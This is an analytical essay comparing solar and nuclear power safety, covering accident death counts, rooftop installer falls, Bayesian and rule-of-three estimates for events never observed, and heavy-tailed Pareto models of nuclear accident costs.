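Our World in Data mentions one accident in the database in which a water tank burst during a construction test at a solar factory, and questions whether the deaths should be attributed to solar power at all. The description fits a 2013 accident in Ulsan, South Korea. *Samsung Engineering CEO dismissed* (Kim, 2013) reports that workers were filling a 1,300-ton tank to check it for cracks when it burst and killed three people. The site was a new plant for polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. If this is the accident in the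 database, it may account for a large share of the deaths in solar's rate.

The Ulsan tank accident qualified because the researchers counted accidents at factories, which are part of the energy chain, as well as at power stations. The accident had nothing to do with sunlight or silicon, just as a fatal fall from scaffolding at a reactor site has nothing to do with uranium, so a comparison should count both kinds of death or neither. A similar accident happened in December 2025, when a newly built water tank exploded during a pressure test at a solar company's factory site in Butibori, India, and killed six workers, according to The Hitavada's *6 workers killed as water tank bursts at Avada plant site* (2025).

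The search also covered only reports in English or in translation, which is a more serious weakness. Even specialists find it hard to trace accidents in the Chinese factories that make most of the world's panels. In *After the explosion at GCL*, Crawford, a chemical engineer with decades in the industry, lists four serious accidents at Chinese polysilicon plants in 2019 and 2020 and notes that few details of injuries or deaths are available.

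### What the later study adds

Kim, Ryu and Sovacool (2021) extended the 2016 database, although Our World in Data states that nobody has. Their study, *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost*, covers 4,450 accidents between 1800 and 2018, including those involving coal, oil and gas. The accidents killed more than 278,000 people. Solar accounts for 8 accidents and 9 deaths, according to the study's table, which Jaak quotes in a forum post of the same title. Nuclear power accounts for 178 accidents and 4,856 deaths.

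Solar had generated roughly 1,800 to 2,500 TWh by the end of 2018, so nine deaths would give it a rate of 0.004 to 0.005 deaths per TWh, about a quarter of the published 0.02. Nuclear's 4,856 deaths give about 0.05, more than ten times the solar rate calculated here. An advantage of this comparison is that one research team counted the deaths for both technologies.

But the solar count is almost certainly too low. Bernreuter Research's *Lessons from the polysilicon plant accidents at Daqo and GCL* describes a 2014 explosion that killed five people at a Mitsubishi polysilicon plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. With the three deaths at Ulsan, that makes eight. Either the researchers missed a well-reported explosion, or they included both accidents and found only one other solar death in the world up to 2018.

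The same post also lists deaths relative to energy produced, but the raw counts are safer to use because the relative figures can't be ordinary death rates. The post lists wind power at 1,764 deaths per million tonnes of oil equivalent (11.6 TWh). With 130 deaths on record, that rate would mean all the world's wind turbines had generated less than 1 TWh.

Factory accidents after 2018 have killed more people than the study's entire solar count. Besides the six at Butibori, five died in a fire at a solar factory under construction in Xuzhou, China, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Shangji Plunges After Five Die in Construction Site Fire*. Explosions at a polysilicon plant in Malaysia killed two people in 2022 and two more in 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *OCI today means Organized Corporate Irresponsibility*. Adding Yokkaichi brings the total since 2013 to 20. Solar generated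 about 12,000 TWh in that time, so these deaths come to less than 0.002 per TWh. Even if ten times as many people died in factory accidents, the rate would be only about 0.02.

### Falls from roofs

Installers' deaths could matter more. Energy Monitor, a news site, reports that most of the solar accidents in the 2016 study were electric shocks from bad wiring or falls from roofs during installation. Solar's death rate therefore includes falls, but only those that reached an academic database or a news report the researchers could read. When one worker falls from a house, the death may appear only in a local paper or in a government table under "roofing" or "construction".

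One often-quoted older figure does try to include them. *Mortality rates (deaths per TWh) from energy sources* (2015), a table in a nuclear science journal, gives rooftop solar 0.44 deaths per TWh, eleven times its figure for nuclear power. The same numbers for solar, wind, oil, gas, hydropower and nuclear appear in *The World’s Deadliest Energy Sources*, a blog post by the solar retailer Energy Matters. The post attributes them to a website called NextBigFuture and describes the exercise as "by no means a scientific study". Publication in a journal made these numbers look more reliable than their origin justifies.

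But a rough calculation shows why falls can't be ignored. About 50 of every 100,000 full-time American roofers die at work each year. If solar installers face the same risk, and fitting a 5-kilowatt system to a roof takes six person-days, then installing a gigawatt of rooftop panels (200,000 such systems) would take about 5,000 worker-years, and about 2.5 installers would die. Over 25 years the panels would generate about 32 TWh, so the rate would be 0.08 deaths per TWh, four times the published figure for solar.

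This figure is probably too high for solar as a whole, because crews at solar farms work on the ground and rooftop installers spend part of their day off the roof. It could be too low in countries where few installers wear a harness. Either way, ordinary falls could plausibly account for more deaths than all the solar accidents in the databases combined.

Even when analysts count falls, dividing deaths so far by output so far makes a fast-growing technology look more dangerous than it is. Installers face most of the danger before a panel produces any electricity, and the panel then runs for a few decades. The calculation above avoids this distortion by using the panels' lifetime output, but the accident databases don't.

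### How one dam changed hydropower's rate

A single accident can greatly change a technology's death rate, as it did for hydropower. Our World in Data calculates a rate of 1.3 deaths per TWh for hydropower, based on about 176,000 deaths and 138,175 TWh between 1965 and 2021. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 accounts for 171,000 of those deaths. Without it, the rate would be 0.04, close to those of nuclear, solar and wind power.

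The choice of dates has the same effect. The earlier version of Ritchie's article put hydropower at about 0.02 deaths per TWh, because its source covered only the years from 1990. Starting from 1965 instead included Banqiao and raised the estimate more than fiftyfold. Dams generated over 2,000 TWh a year throughout 1990–2013, far more than solar did until very recently, yet the deaths recorded in those 24 years were no guide to how many people the worst dam failure could kill.

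Banqiao's toll is uncertain too. The Swiss database gives 26,000 deaths, mostly from drowning. The higher figure also includes people who died later of hunger and disease. With 26,000 deaths, hydropower's rate would be 0.22.

The average accident in Sovacool and colleagues' database killed 267 people, but the median accident killed nobody. If their toll for Banqiao is also 171,000, that one failure accounts for 94% of the deaths from all 686 accidents. Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total.

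### How well the record ranks nuclear and solar

Nuclear power's safety advantage over fossil fuels is well established. Our World in Data attributes 24.6 deaths per TWh to coal and 2.8 to gas, mostly from air pollution. Chernobyl's death toll is highly uncertain, but even 60,000 deaths would put nuclear power at 0.64 per TWh, less than a quarter of the figure for gas.

The record gives a much less precise estimate of nuclear power's own death rate. The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on which tolls in the table are used, even before accounting for chance in the number of disasters.

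Ritchie argues that comparing nuclear with solar at this level is misguided because the uncertainties probably overlap. She is right, and they overlap more than you would expect from her rounded figures of 0.03 deaths per TWh for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. The nuclear rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.64. The solar rate could be as low as 0.005 if the 2021 count is nearly complete, or perhaps as high as 0.08 if most panels are on roofs and installers die as often as roofers. We therefore can't tell from her figures which technology kills more people per TWh.

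But Ritchie goes too far when she adds that wind and solar are "just as safe" as nuclear power. Overlapping ranges don't show that two rates are equal, and most of nuclear's range is above solar's. If the linear no-threshold model is roughly right, nuclear power has probably killed more people per TWh than solar has. If small doses are harmless, the two rates are about equal, and which is higher depends on how many installers' fatal falls from roofs are missing from the databases.

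Better records of falls would improve the estimate of solar's everyday risk, but they can't show how often, if ever, a solar accident would kill a thousand people.

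## Estimating how often something happens when it has never happened

Dividing the number of catastrophes by exposure gives a usable rate for nuclear power, but for solar it gives zero, however short the record. In a 2013 CBC broadcast, a defender of a series of gas pipeline joints called their safety "absolute" because none had ever failed. An opponent replied that the risk might be very small but could never be zero. Breitung and Maes (2015) recount the exchange in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* and ask the more useful question of how small the risk could sensibly be.

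### The rule of three

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which gives the probability of seeing any particular number of events if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. Call the rate λ and the exposure E, so that the expected number of events is λE. The probability of seeing exactly n events is then

P(n) = (λE)ⁿ × e^(−λE) ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (0! is 1). For no events the formula shrinks to e^(−λE). If solar had the same rate of catastrophes as nuclear power, we would expect 0.25 of them by now, and the chance of having seen none would be e^(−0.25), or 78%.

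The same formula gives an upper limit on an unknown rate. We can reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which e^(−λE) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λE = 2.996, so the limit is almost exactly 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An analyst who uses this method many times will set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases. This is different from a 95% probability that solar's rate is below its limit, because calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely each possible rate was before looking at the data.

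The rule also can't show that a rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the figures for a simple case. After 299 trials without an event, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 1 in 100. But an event with a probability of 1 in 200 has a 22% chance of not occurring in 299 trials. The conclusion would then be correct even though the event could still happen.

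### Two nuclear catastrophes against none for solar

With no catastrophes in about 12,500 TWh, solar's upper limit is 3 ÷ 12,500 per TWh, or 24 per 100,000 TWh. Nuclear power has had two in about 100,000 TWh, so the best estimate of its rate is 2 per 100,000 TWh, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 7.2. There would have been a 2.5% chance of two or more catastrophes at the lowest rate in that interval, and the same chance of two or fewer at the highest.

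The interval is wide because it is based on only two events, and a couple more would not narrow it much. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) applied the same method to four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years. Their best estimate was one melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with an interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

Solar's 24 is an upper limit and nuclear's 2 is a best estimate, so comparing them makes solar look twelve times as dangerous when it may not be. The rule of three excludes only high rates, so solar's true rate could be far below 24. Nuclear's upper limit, calculated the same way, is 6.3. Solar's limit is still almost four times as high, entirely because its record is shorter.

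Solar would have to generate 150,000 TWh without a catastrophic failure for its upper limit (3/E) to fall to nuclear's best estimate (2/100,000). That is 1.5 times as much as reactors have ever produced. Solar has about 137,500 TWh to go, which would take 50 years at its 2025 output. If annual output keeps rising by 636 TWh each year, as it did in 2025, solar would reach that total in 2042. According to Ember, output has been doubling roughly every three years, and at that pace solar would reach it in 2036. By then solar alone would be generating about as much as all the world's power stations did in 2025, so the pace is unlikely to last that long.

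Solar could match nuclear's present upper limit much more easily, by generating about 48,000 TWh without a catastrophe. That would take 13 years at its 2025 output.

### Adding half an event

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rates before looking at the record, and uses the record to turn it into a posterior. For Poisson events the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After n events in exposure E, the posterior is another gamma distribution with parameters a + n and b + E. Its mean is

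(a + n) ÷ (b + E)

The prior therefore works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *b* units of exposure. A large *b* means the analyst is confident in the prior, so it will take a lot of real exposure to shift the estimate.

This method is standard practice in nuclear safety. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it. Analysts who want the estimate to depend mostly on the data usually choose the Jeffreys prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. This prior is derived from a mathematical rule that gives consistent answers whether we work with the rate of events or the average gap between them. The posterior mean is (n + 0.5)/E, as if half an event had been added to the record.

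For nuclear power, this gives 2.5 ÷ 100,000, or 2.5 catastrophes per 100,000 TWh. For solar, it gives 0.5 ÷ 12,500, or 4 per 100,000 TWh. Solar's estimated rate is 60% higher than nuclear power's, although solar has never had a catastrophe and nuclear power has had two.

This is only because the extra half-event counts for more in a short record. If solar had produced 100,000 TWh without a catastrophe, its estimate would be 0.5. Its estimate will drop below nuclear's once it has produced a fifth as much electricity, which at recent growth will happen in early 2028. Two more years without a catastrophe would reverse the ranking, though we would learn very little about solar panels from them.

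The mean also doesn't show how spread out solar's posterior is. A small chance of a very high rate pulls the mean up, but the median, which has half the probability on each side, is only 1.8 for solar against 2.2 for nuclear. Under the Jeffreys prior, solar has the higher average rate, but the probability that its rate is actually higher than nuclear's is 46%.

Other methods give other answers. In this table, all figures are catastrophes per 100,000 TWh.

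| Method | Nuclear (two events) | Solar (no events) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events ÷ exposure | 2 | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior, median | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 ÷ exposure if there are no events | 2 | 3.2 |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 2.5 | 4 |
| Flat prior (a = 1, b = 0), mean | 3 | 8 |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | 6.3 | 24 |

The estimates for nuclear differ by a factor of three, while those for solar range from zero to 24, so the solar estimate depends far more on the choice of method than on solar's record.

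*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, provides the third method, a simple formula for comparing medical procedures when one of them has had no complications. One of its examples resembles the problem here. A hospital had two complications from 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.004. It then required a specialist to check each tube's position on an X-ray, and the next 125 tubes caused no complications. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.024 for the new policy, six times the old rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's formula gives 0.0032, which they take as a sign that the policy reduced the risk.

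They are right that an upper limit should not be compared with an ordinary estimate. But at the old rate, 125 tubes would have caused no complications about 61% of the time, so the clean record hardly supports the new policy. If the hospital had stopped counting after 90 tubes, still with no complications, the formula would have given 0.0044, making it look as if the policy had made complications more likely. As with the Jeffreys mean, the conclusion depends on whether the newer record is more than a fifth as long as the older one.

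Breitung and Maes object to another common shortcut, assuming that the first failure will happen on the next trial. This gives an estimate of 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of trials. For large n, that is almost the same as 1/n, the usual estimate after one real failure. They argue that this shifts money towards equipment that has never failed. They prefer a flat prior, which gives 1/(n + 2) after no failures. That is almost as high, but the flat prior gives 2/(n + 2) after one failure, so the two cases stay distinct if the analyst uses it for both.

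### Putting knowledge into the prior

Priors like Jeffreys's are often called noninformative because the data soon outweigh them in most problems. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that this doesn't hold when no events have been observed. In their main example, an established dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The 95th percentile for the new dye's risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors an analyst picks. The flat prior also implies, before any data, a 50% probability that the dye causes a serious reaction in more than half of patients, which no doctor would believe.

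They recommend a prior that reflects what doctors know. They set its mean at the old dye's risk, 0.15%, and allowed a 5% chance that the new dye was more than five times as dangerous. The data from the 167 patients lowered the estimated risk to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old dye's.

The dye example closely matches solar's situation. At the old dye's rate, 167 patients would have had 0.25 reactions on average, the same as the expected number of solar catastrophes at nuclear's rate. Even if the new dye was no safer, there was a 78% chance of seeing no reactions, so it is odd that a clean record should cut the estimate by six-sevenths.

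The cause is the shape of the prior. Winkler and colleagues fitted a distribution equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Because 0.042 is so small, the distribution puts most of the probability extremely close to zero, and half of it on risks below about one in 700 million, even though nobody in the example had claimed to know that. A second distribution of the same family, equivalent to about 0.22 reactions in 148 patients, has the same mean of 0.15% and the same 5% chance of exceeding five times that, but it gives an estimate of 0.07%, three times as high.

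We can apply both priors to solar by setting the mean of each to nuclear's rate of 2 per 100,000 TWh. The third row of the table uses a stronger prior, which treats nuclear's whole record as if it were also solar's.

| Imaginary record behind the prior | Half the prior probability is below one catastrophe in | Solar estimate after 12,500 clean TWh (per 100,000 TWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.042 events in 2,100 TWh | 50 billion TWh | 0.29 |
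| 0.22 events in 11,000 TWh | 380,000 TWh | 0.94 |
| 2 events in 100,000 TWh | 60,000 TWh | 1.8 |

All three analysts start from the same average rate and see the same record, yet their estimates differ sixfold. An analyst therefore needs to state more than the mean of the prior. The first analyst has assumed that solar catastrophes are probably impossible for practical purposes, while the third has assumed that solar panels are about as dangerous as reactors.

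Both assumptions should come from physical facts rather than from the arithmetic. Facts such as how little energy a panel stores and how much toxic liquid a silicon factory holds are the best evidence we have about solar's worst accidents, and they can enter this calculation only through the prior. An analyst should still avoid giving a failure a prior probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could raise it.

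Borrowing a prior from a related record makes it checkable. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, does this for French reactors, which by the end of 2012 had run for 1,874 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity. Reactors elsewhere had five such releases in 13,373 reactor-years, counting three Fukushima reactors separately. If French reactors are twice as safe, the foreign record is equivalent to five releases in 26,746 French reactor-years. Adding France's own record gives five in 28,620 reactor-years, or one in about 5,700. Raju chose the factor of two only as an illustration, and anyone who disagrees with it can try another number and see how the estimate changes. Solar has no such closely related record, so its prior has to combine evidence from several industries.

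### What counts as a trial

All of these calculations assume that events are independent, but accidents at power stations often are not. The 2011 tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because they had one cause. Raju calls this incorrect, arguing that all three meltdowns should count because the exposure includes all three reactors' years of operation.

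Each is right about a different quantity. The average number of meltdowns per reactor-year should include all three Fukushima meltdowns, because an average is valid whether or not the events are linked. But the Poisson interval around that average would be too narrow, because three meltdowns caused by one tsunami provide little more evidence about how often such tsunamis occur than one meltdown would. This report's definition of a catastrophic failure avoids the dispute by counting Fukushima as a single event.

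The problem is more serious for solar, because so many panels and inverters share designs. Suppose that the world's inverters run on ten separate kinds of software, that all ten have worked so far, and that any fatal flaw would have shown up by now. The chance that an eleventh kind has a fatal flaw could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (the solution of (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05). Generating another 12,500 TWh with the same ten kinds would not lower that figure.

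The right unit of exposure also depends on the failure. Electricity output is a reasonable unit for accidents in factories, since more output requires more panels. For the collapse of a solar-based grid, a better unit is the grid-year, meaning one large grid running for one year with solar as its main source of electricity. No large grid has done that yet, so the exposure is zero and the rule of three gives no upper limit.

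With a looser standard for which grids count, we can calculate an upper limit, but it is too high to be useful. If we counted any large grid that got at least a tenth of its electricity from solar, and found 50 such grid-years without a catastrophe, the limit would be 3 ÷ 50, or 6% a year. If 50 such grids were operating, an average of three catastrophes a year would still be consistent with the record. Even 50 might be an overcount, because many European countries share one synchronised grid, so their records are not separate trials. Few engineers would believe the risk is anywhere near 6%, but their reasons come from knowing how grids work, so those reasons also belong in the prior.

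Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. Measured by installed capacity, solar's record is about 9,500 gigawatt-years and nuclear's is about 15,000. The Jeffreys means are then 5 catastrophes per 100,000 gigawatt-years for solar and 17 for nuclear, so solar appears safer. But it takes about five gigawatts of solar panels to match the output of one gigawatt of reactors, and converting both rates back to electricity restores the earlier figures of 4 for solar and 2.5 for nuclear. The rate per TWh is the better measure for choosing how to supply a given amount of electricity.

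A constant rate is another doubtful assumption. Most solar panels are still new, so a fault that appears only after 25 years could hardly have occurred yet. The rate for nuclear power may have changed as well. Rose and Sweeting estimate that the yearly chance of an incident or accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. But most of those events were minor, and there have been too few core melts to tell whether the worst accidents have become rarer at the same pace.

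Analysts can also underestimate a risk if they choose which failures to assess after looking at the record. Nuclear power has had catastrophic core damage, but no catastrophe from a spent-fuel fire or an attack on a plant. Applying the rule of three to each of these gives 3 per 100,000 TWh, which is too low. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. When many failures are possible, a few fairly common ones may by luck not have happened yet, and an analyst who looks only at what hasn't happened will select those.

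A simple correction is to replace the 3 with the natural logarithm of M/0.05, where M is the number of failures on the original list. For a list of five, this is 4.6, so the limit on every unseen nuclear failure becomes 4.6 per 100,000 TWh. The correction requires a complete list. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list is infinite, no useful limit can hold in every case unless it depends on the pattern of failures already seen. For solar, it is easier to count every kind of catastrophe as one type of event. The limit of 24 then covers all of them together, including those nobody has thought of, provided that output is a fair measure of exposure for each.

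### No events is neither no risk nor high risk

The nuclear industry has often treated a short clean record as proof of safety. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. Raju calculates that even 394 reactor-years without a major accident, starting from a flat prior, give only a 33% probability that the rate is below one per 1,000 reactor-years. If the rate were one per 1,000, India would have had a 67% chance of seeing no major accident in 394 reactor-years.

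An influential American study of reactor safety made a similar claim in 1975, noting that some 200 reactor-years had passed without fuel melting. It estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a melt rule out only rates above one in 67 reactor-years. Even if melts had been 100 times as frequent as the study estimated, at one in 200 reactor-years, there would have been a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

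People who distrust solar can make the opposite mistake by treating its upper limit of 24 as an estimate. A government that overstates solar's risk may build something more dangerous instead, so using the upper limit is not necessarily cautious. Winkler and colleagues give an example from one author's family. A newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, which looks cautious, gives a chance of less than 2% that the baby was ill, while their best estimate of that rate gives about 5%. The lower figure would have made the parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

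Solar's clean record is decent evidence that it isn't far worse than nuclear power, but very weak evidence that it is better. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely: that solar catastrophes never happen, and that they happen as often as nuclear ones. A clean record was certain under the first theory and had a 78% chance under the second, so it should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 56%. If the second theory were instead that solar is ten times as dangerous as nuclear power, a clean record would have had only an 8% chance, and the probability of the first theory should rise from 50% to 92%.

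Whether solar is better depends mostly on the prior, so the analyst has to describe it in enough detail for others to challenge. The analyst should define the event and the unit of exposure, and state the imaginary record to which the prior is equivalent. The prior's median and 95th percentile should also be given, because a mean alone can hide a belief as extreme as one catastrophe in 50 billion TWh. Finally, the analyst should identify the evidence behind these numbers and show how much the result changes when someone with a different view of solar sets the prior.

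The evidence for the prior must also be separate from the record that will update it. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, point out that experts should choose a prior without knowing the data. Experts on solar power cannot do that, because they all know it has never had a catastrophe. If they let that fact lower their prior and then update it with the 12,500 TWh record, they count the same evidence twice. A prior based on chemical accidents, grid failures and the physics of the equipment is less prone to this error, because most of that evidence would be the same if solar had already had a disaster.

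## Estimating how bad the worst accidents could be

In the rates calculated so far, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100,000. To estimate expected harm, we also need to know how large accidents can get, and past accidents are a poor guide to that if a few of them cause most of the harm.

### Why averages mislead when the tail is heavy

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size u, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

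P(X > x) = (u ÷ x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare, but if α is 0.55, they are only about 3.5 times as rare (10^0.55).

In the second case, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add up to about 2.8 times as much in the long run as losses between $100 million and $1 billion, because they are ten times as large and only 3.5 times as rare. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add up to about 2.8 times as much as those between $1 billion and $10 billion. The total keeps growing with each step, so the distribution has no finite mean. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

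Any real record still has an average, but it depends heavily on the largest loss so far. With α at 0.55, the largest loss typically makes up about 45% of the total (1 − α). The average tends to rise as the record gets longer, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant loss. Ten times as many losses typically give an average more than six times as high. An analyst who averages a short record will therefore usually underestimate the risk, but may greatly overestimate it just after a disaster.

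### What 174 nuclear accidents cost

Most nuclear accidents kill nobody, so there are too few death tolls to fit a curve to. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) instead measures the severity of each accident by its cost. The accidents were found by searching published reports for a term such as "nuclear power" in the same sentence as a word such as "accident" or "leak". The paper covers the whole nuclear energy chain and counts accidents by the same rule as the later study of low-carbon energy by Sovacool and colleagues. The costs include clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The resulting dataset has 174 events since 1946, with costs in 2013 dollars.

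Small events often go unreported, so they fitted their models only to losses above $20 million. The rate of such losses had fallen since the 1970s and levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. For losses since 1980, α was about 0.55. Fukushima cost $166 billion, nearly 60% of the damage in the database. Sornette had found a slightly lighter tail (α = 0.7) in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which also compared recorded losses with the industry's models.

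With 59 losses since 1980, the standard error of α is only about 0.07, so α is very probably below 1 if the Pareto model is right. Two further claims in the 2015 study have weaker support. The first is that the tail became heavier after the Three Mile Island accident because reforms prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. The median loss did fall, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But if the later tail had applied all along, there would still have been a 19% chance that none of the 44 earlier losses exceeded $8.2 billion, the largest recorded in that period, so the early record may have lacked a giant loss by luck.

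The second claim is that the largest accidents are "dragon-kings", meaning that they are even larger than a Pareto distribution would predict because some accidents run out of control. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) supports this claim, more clearly for radiation releases than for dollar losses. Four releases cluster far above the rest, and a model with a separate group for them fits significantly better. But one of the four is Three Mile Island, which was expected to cause fewer than one cancer death. It scores 7.9 on the scale used, almost the same as Chernobyl's 8.0, because the scale counts all radioactivity equally. Three Mile Island released mostly xenon, a gas that disperses without contaminating land. For dollar losses, the test gave a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

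### The assumed worst case decides the average

Actual losses can't be infinite, so an analyst can cap them at some maximum c. The mean loss is then

α ÷ (1 − α) × (c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) ÷ (u^(−α) − c^(−α))

The table uses this formula with α = 0.55 and u = $20 million. The last column assumes one such loss a year and nuclear power's 2025 output of 2,702 TWh.

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss per event | Cost per megawatt-hour |
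| --- | --- | --- |
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | $1.4 billion | $0.52 |
| $1.66 trillion | $4.0 billion | $1.47 |
| $16.6 trillion | $11.3 billion | $4.16 |

Each tenfold increase in the cap multiplies the mean by about 2.8 (10^0.45). Wheatley and colleagues quote $1.5 billion for the first case, but two rows of their table appear to be swapped, and that figure belongs to a model with an even heavier tail.

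The record doesn't show which cap is right. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are fairly close to reactors, and that abandoning such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Anyone who finds this plausible will calculate an average about eight times as high as someone who treats Fukushima as the worst case. More data on small accidents would not settle the disagreement, because it depends on how much radioactive material could escape from a reactor, where the wind would carry it and how many people live there.

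A heavy tail does not by itself mean that nuclear power is not worth its cost, since even the $4.16 in the last row is a small part of what electricity usually costs. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) assumed that an accident that damages a reactor's core happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and costs $100 billion on average. That comes to $10 million per reactor-year, or about $1 per megawatt-hour for a reactor producing 10 TWh a year. The paper found this similar to the accident costs of renewables and several times lower than those of fossil fuels. The average reactor produces nearer 6.5 TWh a year, which raises the figure to about $1.50, almost the same as the middle row of the table. But the $100 billion average depends on an assumption about how bad the worst accidents could be.

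### Testing the forecasts

The 2015 study also estimated that a loss at least as large as Three Mile Island's had a 50% chance of occurring within 10 years, one as large as Chernobyl's within 27 years and one as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. Each forecast is based on the yearly number of events multiplied by the probability that an event exceeds the given size. These three use the highest accident rate and the heavier tail. With the lowest rate and the plain Pareto tail, the Fukushima figure rises to about 130 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), the journal summary of this work, gave a range of 60 to 150 years.

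The ten years covered by the first forecast ended in April 2025. No power reactor is known to have melted down since Fukushima. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, rated two events in 2024 at level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. A worker was contaminated in each. The study counts only unintentional events, so it would exclude Russia's 2022 seizure of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which shut down six reactors.

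However, the forecast was about cost, and the study estimated that Three Mile Island cost only $2.8 billion. France's nuclear output fell by about 80 TWh in 2022, partly because of corroded pipes. Replacing even half of that at $100 per megawatt-hour, well below European market prices that year, would have cost $4 billion. The forecast probably came true if the corrosion counts as one event, but otherwise nothing since 2015 clearly qualifies. The Zurich group's later database leaves out some industry-wide costs of shared defects, because often no single event caused them.

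Even if the forecast clearly failed, we would learn little about the true rate. If the forecast rate were right, there would be a 45% chance of no such loss between April 2015 and December 2026. If the true rate were a fifth of the forecast rate, the chance would be 85%. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after a period with no such loss, give the lower one a probability of only about 66%.

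### How reliable the prices are

The estimated costs of the largest accidents have changed a great deal as the researchers revised their data. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, lists the costs from the published version of the study, which covered 216 events. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, re-estimated the costs for a new database of about 900 events. All figures are in billions of dollars.

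| Accident | 2015 preprint | 2016 version | 2018 database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |

Inflation explains very little of this. The estimated cost of Chernobyl rose eightfold in a year, which cut Fukushima's share of all damage from nearly 60% to about a third. Safety improvements at other reactors around the world, put at $100–200 billion, make up most of the 2018 figure for Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge a case for leaving these out because they were beneficial. Some estimates fell, such as the one for a 1982 accident at another Chernobyl reactor, which went from $1.1 billion to between $10 million and $100 million.

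These problems can also affect comparisons between technologies. Kim and colleagues (2021) estimated that all energy accidents between 1800 and 2018 caused $421 billion in damage, and attributed 62% of it to nuclear power. Yet in the 2016 study, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone cost $425 billion. Sovacool worked on both studies, so the 2021 total probably uses an older, lower estimate for Chernobyl.

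Another weakness is that the press releases and newspaper articles in the 2015 study were in English. Its event rate for North America since 1980 is three times that for Western Europe. American reactors may have had more costly accidents, but their accidents are also easier to find in English. Missing some of the smaller losses would make the estimated accident rate too low and the estimated tail too heavy. But α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 when the researchers raised the minimum loss from $20 million towards $1 billion, so missing small events probably don't explain the whole result.

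The 2018 database addresses some of these problems. More than 90% of its events have official sources, and a nuclear engineering expert reviewed them. The group that built it calls it "of much higher quality" than the earlier one. Three accidents still account for about 80% of the total cost, so the conclusion that a few events dominate is much more reliable than any single cost estimate or forecast. The group's collection has since grown to 1,250 events, according to *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*. The added events help show how accidents begin, but there are still only three very large accidents from which to estimate the tail.

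In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) used that larger collection and again found a Pareto distribution, this time in the severity of near misses. They attribute 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems and calculate that designs focused on those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

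Dollar losses are also a poor measure of deaths. A 2007 earthquake shut down Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant at a cost of at least $12.6 billion, but the event rated 0 on the INES scale. A 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers and cost at most $300 million. In the 2018 estimates, harm to life and health makes up less than 10% of Fukushima's cost and probably less than 25% of Chernobyl's. The Pareto exponent for losses therefore can't simply be applied to death tolls.

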